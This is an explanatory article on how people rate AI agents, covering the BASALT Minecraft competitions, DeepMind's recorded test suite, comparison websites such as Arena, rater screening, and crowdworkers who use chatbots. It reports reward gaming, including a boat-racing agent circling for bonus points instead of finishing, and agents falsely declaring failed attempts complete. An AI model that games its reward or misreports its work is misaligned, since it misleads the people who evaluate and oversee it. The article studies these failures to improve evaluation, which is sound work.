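# Human crowd ratings of AI agents: reliability, cost and the risk of optimising for approval

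## Why people are asked to rate AI agents

Human ratings of AI agents are people's judgements of how well an AI system has carried out a task. Researchers and companies collect them when no program can reliably tell a good result from a bad one, which is common. A program can confirm that a chess game ended in checkmate, but not that a holiday plan suits the family that asked for it, or that a redesigned web page is pleasant to use. Developers use the ratings to compare agents, train them, and decide whether they are fit for release.

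### Agents and trajectories

An agent is an AI system that carries out a task by taking a series of actions in an environment, such as a game, a web browser, a codebase or a room with a robot in it. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent design, describes a loop in which the agent receives an observation, updates its record of the situation, chooses and carries out an action, and uses the result to choose the next one. A chatbot that answers one question and stops does not go through this loop, and neither does a script that repeats the same steps whatever happens. Many recent agents are built around a language model, which developers connect to tools such as a browser, a computer interface and a memory. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains that the resulting system can pursue a user's goal, stated in ordinary language, with much less human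 oversight or help.

A trajectory is the full record, in order, of what the agent observed, did and said during one attempt. Its form depends on the environment. In the video game Minecraft, it consists of twenty screenshots per second of play, each paired with the keys and mouse movements of that moment. For a mobile phone agent, it may contain screenshots, taps and the agent's written reasoning. Raters in *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026) could inspect these step by step or play them back as a video.

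Agent trajectories are long. Building a house in Minecraft takes a person about six and a half minutes on average, or nearly 8,000 observation-action pairs. Raters can usually read a chatbot's whole answer, but they often have to judge an agent from a video or a selection of steps.

### A task that is easy to recognise and hard to define

The BASALT competitions show why some tasks resist automatic scoring. Researchers from the University of California, Berkeley, and several other institutions ran them in 2021 and 2022 at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. They set entrants four tasks in Minecraft, a game in which players explore an open landscape and build with blocks. One task was to build a waterfall and take a scenic picture of it. *Combining Learning from Human Feedback and Knowledge Engineering to Solve Hierarchical Tasks* (2021), by that year's winning team, reproduces the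 official wording, which asks for "a beautiful waterfall". The agent starts in steep hills with two buckets of water, and one bucket is enough for a large fall. Minecraft has no camera, so in 2021 the agent threw a snowball to mark when it took the picture.

Suppose a programmer has to write a reward function for this task, a program that scores what the agent does. If the program only checked that the agent emptied a bucket, water poured into a ditch would pass. If it required the water to fall ten blocks, a waterfall hidden in a narrow shaft would pass. If it also required water to fill a fifth of the picture, an agent could pass by standing right up against the stream. Each condition rules out one kind of failure, but none comes close to defining "beautiful" or "scenic".

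Shah, Wang and colleagues (2022) explain in *Retrospective on the 2021 MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback* that the organisers chose tasks involving concepts that a program cannot easily identify, because designers of real systems often face the same difficulty. The paper describes an agent in the boat-racing game CoastRunners that circled endlessly to collect bonus items, raising its score without ever finishing the race. The designers had meant the score as a sign of good racing, but training rewarded only the score.

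Rough stand-in measures have the same weakness. In *BEDD*, a dataset of recordings and ratings from the competition, Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues (2023) estimated how many blocks a player had placed by counting right mouse clicks, and how far the player had travelled by counting presses of the movement keys. They suggest watching these counts during training but warn developers against optimising for them, because agents can easily exploit them.

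In 2022, the agent of the winning team, GoUp, made waterfalls at a rate close to that of human players, so a program that only looked for falling water would have put it almost level with them. Human raters placed it well behind the human players on the other questions about the task, including the choice of location and the quality of the photograph. *Towards Solving Fuzzy Tasks with Human Feedback* (Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues, 2023) reports scores based on the raters' overall judgements: 1.21 for GoUp, 1.94 and 2.42 for two expert human players, and −1.29 for an agent that acted at random.

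Programs can score many agent tasks automatically. The same Minecraft benchmark includes one, making a diamond shovel, in which the agent earns points for each material it obtains. But a scoring program can be wrong even when a task looks easy to check. Caban (2026), in *Measurement Without Validity*, cites a review of ten popular agent benchmarks which found that agents that did nothing passed 38% of airline-booking tasks. A program may also check only one aspect of a task. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) separately considers whether an agent handled the task, whether it respected the policy, and whether its decision to commit to an action was right. For example, an agent might complete a customer's request by issuing a refund that breaks the shop's rules.

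People are asked to rate AI agents mainly because they can judge an agent's work from a plain-English description of the task. In *The MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback*, Shah, Wild and colleagues (2021) call human evaluation "an unavoidable evil" because people vary and make mistakes, but any other measure would probably need a formal definition of the task, which nobody has.

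A language model can also read a plain description, and according to Caban, using such models as automatic judges is the prevailing practice in benchmarks. Researchers still rely on people to check whether the judges are right. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* takes the labels of nine graduate students as the correct answers and scores the automatic judges against them. One reason to check is that language-model judges prefer their own responses 70% more often than people do, as Arena, a website on which people compare AI systems, reported in October 2026.

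### Measuring an agent and training it

Ratings have two uses, the first of which is measurement. An evaluator may want to know which of two agents is better, or whether an agent is good enough, and answering one question does not answer the other. BASALT raters watched videos of two attempts and chose the better one, and the organisers turned thousands of these choices into a ranking. A ranking of agents alone would not have shown whether the best one was any good, so the 2022 ranking also included two human experts. The graduate students who rated the phone agent judged directly whether it was good enough, marking 492 attempts as successes and 439 as failures.

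The second use is training, in which developers change the agent so that people will rate it more highly. The best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Developers begin with a model that can already attempt the task. People compare its attempts, usually two at a time, and say which is better. The developers use many of these choices to train a second program, the reward model, which scores new attempts by predicting how much people would like them. They then gradually adjust the first model so that its attempts earn higher scores.

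RLHF grew out of the same difficulty as BASALT. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) traces the method to "hard-to-specify problems", first in the control of agents and later in language models, where ChatGPT made it famous. Experiments by Christiano and colleagues in 2017 set the pattern for it. Where a program can check the answer, as in much of mathematics, developers now also train on the result of that check, so human ratings are most needed for tasks that a program can't check.

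In practice the two uses overlap. A developer who builds ten versions of an agent and keeps the one that raters like best is selecting for approval, even if none of the versions was trained on the ratings. When Arena's site was still called LMArena, its team told visitors that their preferences had already changed how companies train models and which ones they release.

The same ratings can also be used both to train a model and to test it. In October 2026 Arena described training image-making models on 5 million of its site's votes, together with scores based on written criteria. One of the models, FLUX.2-dev, rose to second place on the site's leaderboard for image models. These models are not agents, but the example is relevant to agents. Because the site's votes supplied both part of the training and the test, the rise is good evidence that the model now pleases that site's voters. We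 would need separate evidence to know whether it also serves people who use images for other purposes.

### Intended outcome, rater approval and learned reward

Three things are easy to confuse when people rate agents. The intended outcome is what the people who set the task wanted, whether or not a rater can see it. In the waterfall task, this is a beautiful waterfall that the agent made itself, shown in a well-composed picture. Rater approval is the judgement that raters give with the time, knowledge and view they have. In this task, it is a worker's choice between two videos. The learned reward is the score that a reward model gives as a prediction of rater approval. The model is trained on many such choices and then scores attempts that no person will watch.

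Raters can misjudge whether an agent achieved the intended outcome because they overlook something that matters or give weight to something that does not. Shah, Wild and colleagues expected this in their competition and accepted it. They wrote that entrants should aim for high ratings, regardless of what the organisers themselves cared about, but that in real applications it would be important to ensure that ratings correspond to real-world value. A hospital or bank that deploys an agent, for example, cannot define success as approval from raters.

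The competition's organisers wanted to encourage research on agents that learn from human feedback, but raters saw only videos of play, which do not show how a team built its agent. The winners of both years combined learned parts with hand-written rules, as the competition permitted. In 2022 the team KAIROS kept closer to the organisers' purpose, with an agent that learned from human comparisons, but finished well down the ranking. Milani and colleagues treat this as a general problem for competitions, since there is usually some way to place high without following the intent. They responded with separate research prizes, one of which went to KAIROS.

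A learned reward can also differ from what raters approve of. In 2021 the team NotYourRL trained a reward model for each task but had no time to collect human choices, so it used a rule instead: a human player's clip beats an agent's, a trained agent's clip beats a random agent's, and a later clip beats an earlier one. The reward models picked the preferred clip more than 80% of the time on all four tasks, but training on their scores did not visibly improve the agents, and the team left the models out of its entry. The 80% figure measured only agreement with the team's rule. Shah and colleagues suggest that real human feedback would most likely have helped. Even with that feedback, a reward model can only estimate what people think, and Lambert calls its signal "at best a proxy objective".

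### Agreement and correctness

Reliability is how consistently raters judge the same behaviour. Validity is whether their judgements reflect what the evaluation is meant to measure. Reliability does not prove validity, but it can be mistaken for proof because agreement is often easier to compute than correctness.

Suppose an agent is asked to build a waterfall and photograph it, but instead takes a good picture of a waterfall that was already there. Five raters see only the task description and the picture, and all five wrongly mark the attempt as a success. Five more raters with the same picture would very likely make the same mistake, and their agreement would make the result look even more reliable. A real agent behaved similarly. The organisers of BASALT gave entrants a simple agent that imitated human players, and it learned to go near waterfalls but usually didn't create any, probably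 because pouring water was only a tiny fraction of what the human players did. BASALT's raters watched videos, so they had a chance to notice that the agent hadn't built the waterfall.

*Modernizing Ground Truth* (2026), on AI in education, makes the same point about people who label data: a team can agree perfectly and still share a misconception. If they agree closely on which pupils are engaged but overlook those who engage quietly, a program that learns from their labels will overlook those pupils too. Caban applies the argument to agents tested on simulated users. If the simulation misrepresents how some people speak, the raters will all be judging the same distorted conversation, and their agreement will not show how well the agent works for those people.

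Disagreement between raters is harder to interpret because it may come from carelessness, an unclear question or real differences between people. For example, two raters who disagree about whether a picture is scenic may both have looked at it carefully. Averaging over many raters cancels much of the noise when their errors are independent, but it does not remove an error that all of them share.

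### Who the raters are

Many raters are crowdworkers, whom researchers recruit in large numbers through an online platform and pay for small tasks. The 2021 BASALT competition used a small pool of contractors. In 2022 the organisers used Amazon Mechanical Turk, a crowdwork marketplace, and the resulting dataset contains 3,049 comparisons by 65 workers.

AI companies also contract specialists. Mint's *Job seekers find a new source of income* (2026) reports that one broker, Mercor, hired more than 30,000 contractors in 2025 for clients that have included OpenAI and Anthropic. Mercor looks for astronomers, psychologists, lawyers and other specialists to review and criticise what language models produce. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) names several competing brokers, including Surge and Outlier, and describes similar work in which contractors write difficult prompts, evaluate a model's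 reasoning and grade its output for quality and accuracy.

Volunteers rate AI systems on comparison websites. On Arena, the largest share of votes comes from visitors who put a request to two anonymous models and choose the better response. The company reports more than 10 million monthly users and a total of 82 million votes. Arena ranks agents by analysing millions of interactions in which people use them for their own work, such as software engineering or financial analysis, rather than relying on votes between pairs.

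Finally, users rate the products they use. According to Lambert, a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button beside a response is one of the most common ways to collect feedback on released models. Some companies also show a user two responses and ask which is better. The company may train on these ratings or only use them to compare versions. A user knows better than a hired rater what the request was for, but may press the button without looking at the steps the agent took. A crowdworker has time set aside to watch a recording of those steps, but knows the purpose only from the task description.

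## Choosing what raters see and what they are asked

The designer of an evaluation decides whether raters work with the agent themselves or watch a recording later, and whether the recording shows every step or only the finished product. The designer also chooses whether to ask for a verdict, a score or a preference between two attempts. These choices limit what the ratings can measure, because even careful raters cannot judge something the evaluation left out.

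### Live interaction or a recording

In a live evaluation, a person gives the agent instructions, watches what it does and judges it on the spot. This is as close as an evaluation comes to ordinary use, because the person can correct the agent, change their mind halfway through, or answer when the agent asks which of two dates they meant. A recording of an agent working without a user cannot show how it handles these situations.

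Live evaluation takes a lot of people's time, however, and each agent faces different requests. DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, had both problems when evaluating agents in the Playhouse, a simulated house full of furniture and objects that players can move. One player, the setter, gives instructions or asks questions, and another, the solver, responds. People played the setter and the agent played the solver, in five-minute episodes with an average of 3.5 instructions each. *Evaluating Multimodal Interactive Agents* (DeepMind Interactive Agents Team, 2022) reports an average of about 2,200 episodes per agent, or roughly 183 hours of play.

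Scores varied between people, and between sessions with the same person. People also gave somewhat easier instructions to weaker agents, which made success rates hard to compare. An agent that completes 60% of easy requests may well be worse than one that completes 55% of hard ones.

The team already had two automatic measures, but neither was a good substitute for human ratings. One was log probability, which measures how much probability the agent's model assigned to the actions human players took. It weights every action equally, but players spend much of their time doing nothing in particular, so a mistake at the moment when the agent should grasp an object barely changes the average. The other was a set of scripted tests, each with its own scoring program. For a lifting task, the programmer had to decide how high an object must be to count as lifted, and no simple program could score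 an answer to "what are you looking at right now".

### The Standardised Test Suite

In 2022, the team addressed this by putting every agent into the same recorded scenes. They went through a month of games between two people and picked 160 scenes, ten in each of 16 categories of behaviour. The scenes ranged from easy to hard, and the team kept them out of the agents' training data.

For each scene, the simulator replayed the beginning of the recording and made the agent repeat the human solver's actions. At a set moment, such as just after the setter gave an instruction, the agent began acting on its own for a fixed time. A rater later watched the video, skipping through it freely, and placed one marker at the first moment of success or failure. In one scene, the setter asks the solver to take a pillow and touch the candle to the right of a yellow candle. One agent instead picked up the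 yellow candle and touched a cushion with it.

Agents do not act the same way every time, so each attempted every scene ten times, making 1,600 attempts per agent. An agent's score was the percentage that raters marked as successes.

Evaluating an agent this way took less than a sixth of the human hours of live evaluation. The team explains that watching a video is quicker than thinking up an instruction and playing it through. Part of the saving probably also came from judging fewer attempts, since 2,200 live episodes contain about 7,700 instructions. The suite let the laboratory evaluate 5.5 times as many agents a month with 25% fewer raters. It also let the laboratory test an agent too large to respond in real time, as live evaluation requires.

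The faster method is only useful if it puts agents in much the same order as live evaluation. The team measured this with a rank correlation, which is 1 when two orders are identical and 0 when they are unrelated. The suite's correlation with live evaluation was 0.81, compared with 0.64 for the scripted tests and 0.46 for log probability. All the agents were variations on one design, and the researchers had deliberately handicapped some, for example by removing their vision. Ranking a blind agent below a sighted one is easier than separating two good agents, so the suite might rank closely matched agents less accurately than 0.81 suggests.

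In the breakdown by category, the agent without vision did reasonably well on questions but failed almost completely when it had to follow instructions. Many of the questions have only a few possible answers, so correct guesses would have inflated an overall percentage.

The team checked its raters with reference items, which were attempts whose correct judgement it already knew. The raters' balanced accuracy, the average of their accuracy on true successes and on true failures, was close to 90%. When raters judged human players on the same scenes, the average player scored only about 73%, although experts could come close to 100%. The agents had roughly caught up with the average player, but this was a lower standard than it sounds because some players handled the controls badly or misread the instruction, and some raters failed people for minor faults.

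The method requires restoring an exact earlier state, which is seldom possible outside a simulator. A developer can restore a copy of a codebase, but not a kitchen or somebody else's live website. The human setter is also absent once the agent takes control, so the suite could not test two-way conversation, or even whether an agent could hand an object to the other player. The laboratory still needed live evaluation for those abilities.

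### How much of the attempt to show

Showing raters only the final product saves the most time, and it makes sense when the user will see nothing else. But it would often have been misleading in the BASALT competition's Minecraft tasks. Agents had to find a cave, make a waterfall, build a pen beside a village house and lead a matching pair of farm animals into it, and build a new house in the style of its neighbours without damaging the village. A picture of the finished house would not show whether the agent had damaged the one next door, and raters could not tell from a picture of a waterfall whether the agent had made it.

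A clip works well when the question is about a single instruction, as in DeepMind's suite. It is riskier when an early mistake can spoil the result, or when the agent may undo its work after the clip ends.

Researchers who need reliable labels for current agents usually show raters the whole trajectory. In *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation*, the graduate students who rated phone agents saw every step, including screenshots from before and after each action. *OSReward* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar setup, a website built for rating agents that operate browsers, phones, and Windows and Ubuntu computers. Annotators had to read every screenshot, thought and action before judging an attempt, which could be up to 100 steps long.

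This evidence let raters apply a strict rule that an attempt failed if the agent gave the correct answer without obtaining or checking it in the environment. For example, an agent might correctly guess the current price of a train ticket from memory. A rater who saw only the answer would pass it, but the user could not rely on the agent to be right next time.

But more material does not always lead to better judgements. In the phone-agent study, GPT-5-mini judged with 87.1% accuracy when given three full-size screenshots and 91.2% when given 16 smaller ones, but only 86.6% when given 192 tiny ones. A second model followed the same pattern. People take in video differently, so these results cannot be used to work out how many screenshots a person needs. But people face a similar trade-off. A rater who speeds through a long recording sees every step but may not be able to read the screen.

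The agent's written reasoning is useful for working out why an attempt failed, but it is the agent's own account, and a rater may believe it without checking. Sun and colleagues found that automatic judges relied more on this account than on the screenshots, and accepted failed attempts that the agent had declared complete far more often than they rejected real successes. Designers could guard against the same error in people by asking raters to judge the attempt from the screenshots before they see the reasoning.

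### Pass or fail, a score, or a choice between two

Pass-or-fail judgements can be used to measure how often an agent succeeds, which is what matters most before release, but evaluators have defined success differently. DeepMind's raters marked whichever came first, success or failure, so an agent that failed and then recovered was still marked as failing. The phone-agent researchers instructed their automatic judge to pass an agent that corrected its mistakes and reached the goal. The same trajectory could therefore pass one evaluation and fail the other, so a success rate is hard to interpret without knowing which rule was used.

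A pass-or-fail rating also gives a clumsy success and an elegant one the same result. A numeric scale can separate them, but raters may not agree on what a 7 means. *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the length of the scale matters. Twelve graduate students scored 150 text items, including summaries, answers to questions and moral choices, on scales of 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100. Each student scored every item on all three scales, in random order, and could use fractions. Six language models scored the same items.

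The researchers measured agreement with the intraclass correlation coefficient, which is 1 when scores match exactly and falls when one group scores consistently higher than the other. Agreement between the students' average score and the models' average was highest on the 0–5 scale, at 0.853, compared with 0.840 on 0–100 and 0.805 on 0–10. The order varied by type of item, and for open-ended questions from the MT-Bench benchmark, agreement was highest on the 0–10 scale.

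The study gives evaluators who use only human raters little reason to prefer one scale over another. The reliability of its panel of twelve students ranged only from 0.941 to 0.957 across the scales, though a single rater would be less reliable. The study did not include pass-or-fail judgements or pairwise comparisons, and nobody in it watched an agent. Li and colleagues cite earlier research on human ratings of computer-generated language in which fine-grained scales tended to give more consistent results than coarse or binary ones. The case for a 0–5 scale is strongest when people and automatic judges have to use the same one.

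Raters don't need a shared scale to make pairwise comparisons. Two raters may disagree widely about what deserves a 7 for scenery and still agree on which of two waterfalls is more scenic. However, a comparison doesn't show whether either attempt is useful, so raters can prefer one when both are useless.

The written explanations from BASALT suggest that this happened fairly often. Milani and colleagues sorted the raters' reasons by tone, and 32% were negative for the animal pen task, compared with 7% for the cave-finding task. Many of the raters comparing animal pens were probably choosing the less bad of two failures. A ranking built from their choices would count such a win the same as any other.

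Some forms recover part of this information by adding more buttons. A draw button lets people say they see no difference instead of picking a side at random. A "both bad" button separates ties between two failures from ties between two successes. NVIDIA describes a tool for comparing model outputs that also records the strength of a preference. Annotators can prefer or strongly prefer either output, call a tie, mark both as bad, or skip the pair. Asking about strength brings back some of the difficulty with scales, because one person's "strongly" may be another's mild preference.

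### One overall question or several

Asking raters which agent did better overall lets them weigh everything that matters to them, including things the designer did not think of, but their answers do not reveal how they weighed it. If one agent takes a better photograph and the other builds a better waterfall, the overall choice does not show that each agent did better at one of the two.

Raters using the 2022 BASALT form made both kinds of judgement about each pair of videos. They answered at least one factual question about what the players had achieved, choosing left, right or both. Four to seven further questions were comparisons, such as which player seemed more human, with options for a draw and "not applicable". Raters also chose the better player overall, or declared a draw, and explained their choice in writing. Milani and colleagues collected 27,905 answers, about nine per pair,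 and the explanations averaged 37 words. They also ask anyone who tests a new agent on the benchmark to use a fixed set of Minecraft worlds, so that no agent benefits from easier terrain.

The detailed answers showed that the winning team's agent chose worse places for its waterfalls than people did. A developer can act on that, but couldn't learn what to fix from a low overall rank. The explanations also helped expose careless work, as some workers gave the same answer to every task.

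More recent forms ask about problems specific to agents. The students rating phone agents recorded whether the task was achievable, whether the agent succeeded, how direct its route was, whether it caused side effects, and whether it got stuck repeating itself. The question about achievability keeps an impossible task from counting against the agent. The question about side effects covers cases where an agent sends the right message but deletes another in the process.

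Sun and colleagues asked annotators different questions depending on whether an attempt passed or failed, so nobody had to grade the efficiency of an attempt that didn't work. If it passed, annotators scored it 0, 0.5 or 1 for how well the actions matched the intent of the task, and again for how few steps it wasted. If it failed, they recorded the kinds of error responsible, such as misreading the screen or forgetting an earlier step. Faulty reasoning or planning contributed to 86% of the failures.

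Every extra question takes time, and someone has to decide how much each answer counts. BASALT based its scores on the overall choice and used the other answers to interpret those scores. A hospital choosing an agent might sensibly reject any agent with a serious side effect, however much raters liked it overall.

### Websites where people compare agents on their own tasks

In all of these forms, raters judge somebody else's task, whereas comparison websites let people bring their own. Most of these sites follow the pattern of Chatbot Arena (now called Arena), where visitors vote between two unnamed models. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) explains that visitors can continue the conversation before they vote, and can also call a tie or mark both models as bad. The site chooses the models and reveals their names only after the vote, so a famous name cannot sway the result.

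Developers have since adapted this pattern to agents. *BrowserArena* (2025) describes a website built on Chatbot Arena's published code. The user enters a task, and the site picks two language models at random, each of which operates its own web browser. The user then sees both results and votes. On *SWE-Agent-Arena*, two unnamed coding agents work on the same software task in identical, isolated environments, and the community then votes.

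Code Arena, which launched in November 2025, asks people to judge working software. LMArena's *The Next Stage of AI Coding Evaluation Is Here* gives the example of a request for a text editor with a dark mode. The models plan the job, use tools to write the code and produce a live application. Voters can judge the result by using it, so they don't need to be able to read code. This works for judging design and convenience, but voters may miss a security flaw or untidy code. InfoQ (2025) reported at the launch that support for projects with several files was still to come, so the first comparisons were closer to prototypes than to ordinary software engineering. By 24 February 2026, Arena's ranking for web pages had 123,082 votes on 46 models.

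*CoArena* (Kovuru and Jannu, 2026) proposes showing voters more of the work when agents operate a whole desktop. Both agents start at the same time on identical virtual computers, with the same files, time limit and step limit. Voters see replays of both attempts as well as the results, and can choose a side, declare a tie, reject both or abstain. Kovuru and Jannu make the site themselves. All the figures in their paper are calculated examples or simulations, so the paper explains the design but does not show how well it works in use.

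Their design also allows people other than the user to vote. Kovuru and Jannu argue that whether a result is acceptable often depends on who asked for it, which puts a stranger at a disadvantage. But the site can show the same pair to three people and check whether they agree, which is impossible if only the user votes.

Any site that asks for votes interrupts people who are trying to get something done. *Copilot Arena* (2025) avoids this by working inside a programmer's code editor. It offers two ways to complete a piece of code and counts the one the programmer accepts as the winner. *Copilot Arena* compares single suggestions rather than the work of agents, but it shows that heavy use can produce few votes. It served over 4.5 million suggestions and collected a little over 11,000 judgements, or about one for every 400 suggestions.

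For its own ranking of agents, Arena gives each user a single agent instead of a pair and randomly selects the language model that runs it. The user can approve or disapprove after every turn, and the last of these judgements on a task decides whether it counts as a success. In the first version of the ranking, Arena averaged this with four other measures:

- whether the user's messages contained more praise than complaints
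- whether the user accepted the agent's attempts to correct its mistakes
- how quickly the agent recovered from a failed command
- whether it tried to use a tool that did not exist

Arena revised these measures in November 2026. Random selection means that no model gets easier users on average, and users don't have to review two attempts at the same task. People set 160,480 tasks this way in one week. But a user who sees only one attempt judges it against their own expectations, and the users who choose to give feedback may not be typical of the rest.

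Votes from the public also need checking. *RSI Arena* (2026), which compared chat models at a conference and online, counted a vote only if the voter had had time to read both answers. In its second round, 1,319 of 1,444 ordinary votes passed this and a related check. A site for agents could similarly discard votes from people who never played the recordings. That would remove some careless votes, but it would not show whether people who watched the recordings understood them.

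## Recruiting raters and checking their work

Even a well-designed form depends on raters who understand the task and watch closely. Evaluators usually first decide what raters need to know, then screen for that knowledge, train people with examples, and check answers throughout the rating. The 2022 BASALT competition is a useful example because its organisers published nearly every step, including the quiz they gave applicants.

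### Screening and training

Judging the Minecraft tasks takes some experience of the game. In the cave task, for instance, agents were not allowed to dig down from the surface, and someone who has never played may not be able to tell a natural cave from a freshly dug hole. The organisers therefore asked for workers who had played for at least five hours.

Milani and colleagues describe two filters. Workers could preview the job only if they had completed at least 10,000 jobs on Mechanical Turk and clients had accepted at least 99% of their work. They then took a short quiz, ticking boxes to answer questions such as which creatures can hurt a player or which items a player can eat. In one question, they had to pick the name of a creature from "creeper", "beeper", "leaper" and "reaper". To pass, a worker had to get at least 65% of the boxes right, where a box counted as right if it was correctly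 ticked or correctly left blank.

Someone ticking at random would get about half the boxes right, so the pass mark was fairly low. The quiz also tested facts rather than judgement, and a worker who knows every monster in the game may still be poor at judging whether a new house suits its village. The organisers helped workers judge by including example videos of good attempts and explaining why they were good. A stricter evaluator could also have applicants rate several practice attempts, including bad ones, and go over their mistakes before any rating counts.

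A 99% acceptance rate is a weaker filter than it sounds. It shows how often earlier clients paid for a worker's submissions, often on jobs unrelated to judging videos, and clients pay for almost everything. In *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) found that researchers who recruited paid participants through the platform Prolific approved 99.7% of ordinary submissions and 99.6% of those in which the worker had used ChatGPT for some of the answers. A worker who regularly used ChatGPT this way could easily keep a 99% acceptance rate.

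### Removing bad work

BASALT's raters had to explain each overall choice in at least 100 characters. The organisers read the explanations and removed answers with duplicated or irrelevant text. Although the raters had already passed both filters, Milani and colleagues report removing 12% of answers (417), which left 3,049 from 65 workers. The organisers recommend asking for written explanations in future competitions.

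The 12% includes only the bad work that the organisers noticed. Suppose a rater watches both videos carefully but overlooks the rule that agents must not take animals from the village's existing pens. She prefers the agent that filled its pen faster, even though it did so by taking sheep from those pens. None of the filters would catch her if she has an excellent acceptance rate, knows Minecraft, and writes an original and relevant explanation.

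A mistake like this matters more when a few people give many of the answers. BASALT's busiest worker gave 10% of the answers, and about ten workers gave more than 100 each, together at least a third of the total. An evaluator can limit the damage by capping how many answers one person gives, and can check for it by recalculating the ranking, leaving out each of the busiest raters in turn.

The organisers also suggest checking the scores of the agent that acted at random. It should do badly on everything except avoiding harm, since an agent that achieves nothing rarely damages a village. If raters say it chose good places for its waterfalls, there is a problem with the raters or the form.

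### Reference items and drift

Reference items can catch an honest misunderstanding if the evaluator includes the right ones. DeepMind used them to estimate its raters' accuracy, as described earlier. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) had crowdworkers label the themes in quotations from community conversations. To make their reference items, they first had 15 people label the same set of quotations, then picked the labels on which 13 or 14 people had agreed. They mixed two such items into each worker's batch of 20. Workers failed 11.6% of these checks.

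When evaluators choose reference items by agreement, a misunderstanding shared by most of the first group becomes the correct answer. Evaluators of agents can often avoid this by checking the simulator's log. For example, if the task is to make a waterfall and photograph it, the log shows whether the agent emptied its bucket. An evaluator can then prepare a video of an agent photographing a waterfall that was already there, knowing that the attempt failed. The most useful reference items are failures that look like successes, because even a careless rater will notice an obvious failure, such as an agent drowning in a lake.

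Two items are too few to judge one rater, since someone guessing on pass-or-fail items will get both right a quarter of the time. Results become informative when combined over several batches. With 20 items and a pass mark of 16, a guesser has about a 0.6% chance of passing, while a rater who is right nine times out of ten has a 96% chance.

Raters can also change over time. They may grow tired, become stricter as they see better agents, or begin to recognise the reference items. Evaluators can watch for this by plotting weekly accuracy on reference items, adding new items, and occasionally asking raters to rate again an attempt they judged a month earlier. If ratings of the old attempts have risen too, the latest agent's higher score may come from more lenient raters.

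The share of draws is also worth tracking, although it is harder to interpret. In BASALT it fell from 80% in 2021 to between 28% and 44% in 2022, depending on the task. The agents had improved, which may have made them easier to tell apart, but the organisers had also switched from contractors to Mechanical Turk, which they say could explain the difference.

### Crowdworkers, specialists and users

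Screening can only select for knowledge that somebody in the pool has. If a coding agent rebuilds the checkout page of a small online shop, a crowdworker watching the recording can see that the page loads and the payment goes through. A security engineer might notice that the new code stores card numbers in a plain text file. The shop's owner might notice that the gift message option is gone, and know that half of all December orders use it.

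Spurthi Tallam, a software engineer, makes a similar distinction in the Hindustan Times. A government official can tell whether a chatbot has quoted a rule correctly, and a citizen can tell whether its instructions are possible to follow. In one of her examples, a chatbot accurately explains who qualifies for a scheme but leaves out the application deadline. One reviewer passes the answer because the rules are right, while another fails it because the citizen would apply too late. Someone has to decide what the chatbot is supposed to achieve before either reviewer can be called wrong.

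Tallam's article is an opinion piece and does not measure how often each group misses things. Schroeder and colleagues suggest that specialists, or people with ties to the community being studied, might behave differently from their crowdworkers, but they tested only crowdworkers. The safest course for now is to match the rater to the question. Crowdworkers can judge what is plainly visible in a recording, specialists can check for hidden technical faults, and users can say whether the result met their needs.

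### Raters who use a language model

If a rater asks a chatbot for the answer, the evaluator unknowingly gets a machine's rating instead of a human's. *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West, 2023) contains one of the first estimates of how often crowdworkers do this. The researchers asked Mechanical Turk workers to summarise scientific abstracts, then used keystrokes and a program that recognises machine-written text to estimate that 33–46% had used a language model. Chatbots summarise well, so the temptation to use one was unusually strong.

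In the summer of 2025, Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, gave the same five-minute survey about drones to people on two platforms. They flagged participants as suspected language model users if they copied the survey's text and pasted in at least ten words from elsewhere, pasted something for every open question, or admitted using a language model. They flagged 8% of 50 people on Prolific and 84% of 49 on Mechanical Turk, although everyone had an approval rate above 98%. They could not confirm which answers came from a language model, and some of those who admitted using one may have been clicking at random.

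Sehgal and colleagues had more direct evidence. They matched ChatGPT histories donated by 408 Prolific workers with records of 712,930 submissions, and found that ChatGPT had contributed to 1% of the submissions. The true figure for AI use could be higher, because most of the workers also used other AI services, whose histories they hadn't donated. But they all used ChatGPT at least weekly, which makes them more likely than most workers to use it for submissions.

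These results are compatible, because the 84% is a share of people answering a survey with open questions on one platform, while the 1% is a share of submissions to studies of every kind on another. An evaluator choosing where to recruit should pay more attention to the gap between platforms than to any overall average. In Sehgal and colleagues' sample, the 21 heaviest users, or 5% of the workers, produced 64% of the assisted submissions, so following the same people across many jobs should reveal more than inspecting each answer separately.

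None of these studies observed people rating agents. A video is harder to paste into a chatbot than a paragraph, but workers can easily paste in screenshots or an agent's written log. Asking for clicks instead of text gives little protection, since about half of the assisted submissions involved choices, ratings or other short fixed answers. Prolific's optional detector checks only open-ended questions.

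Written explanations, which worked well for BASALT, have also become a less reliable check on raters. *Detecting the corruption of online questionnaires by artificial intelligence* explains that asking people to justify their answers used to be the best practice for exposing bots, but a language model can now write a plausible justification. BASALT collected its ratings between November 2022 and January 2023, around when ChatGPT was released. An evaluator repeating the method today could ask for details that require watching the video, such as when the agent first went wrong.

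In *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (2023), asking workers not to use language models and making the models harder to use, for example by blocking copy and paste, roughly halved use, from around 30%. But workers who were asked not to use a model left more of the essential keywords out of their summaries.

Xu and Malkin saw a worse side effect when they blocked pasting on Mechanical Turk. In that group, 29% gave useless answers, such as "yes" to an open question or "traffic jam" to one about data policies, and at least 27% may have used a language model anyway. Recording copy and paste is probably more useful than blocking it, but a single copy or paste proves little because people do both for many innocent reasons. In a Prolific pilot study described in *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research*, 45% of participants copied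 or pasted on a page with an open question.

### Automated respondents

A program can also fill in the whole form by itself. In *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, Westwood (2025) built one that gave coherent, human-seeming survey answers and evaded the checks he set. He concluded that researchers can no longer assume a coherent answer comes from a person.

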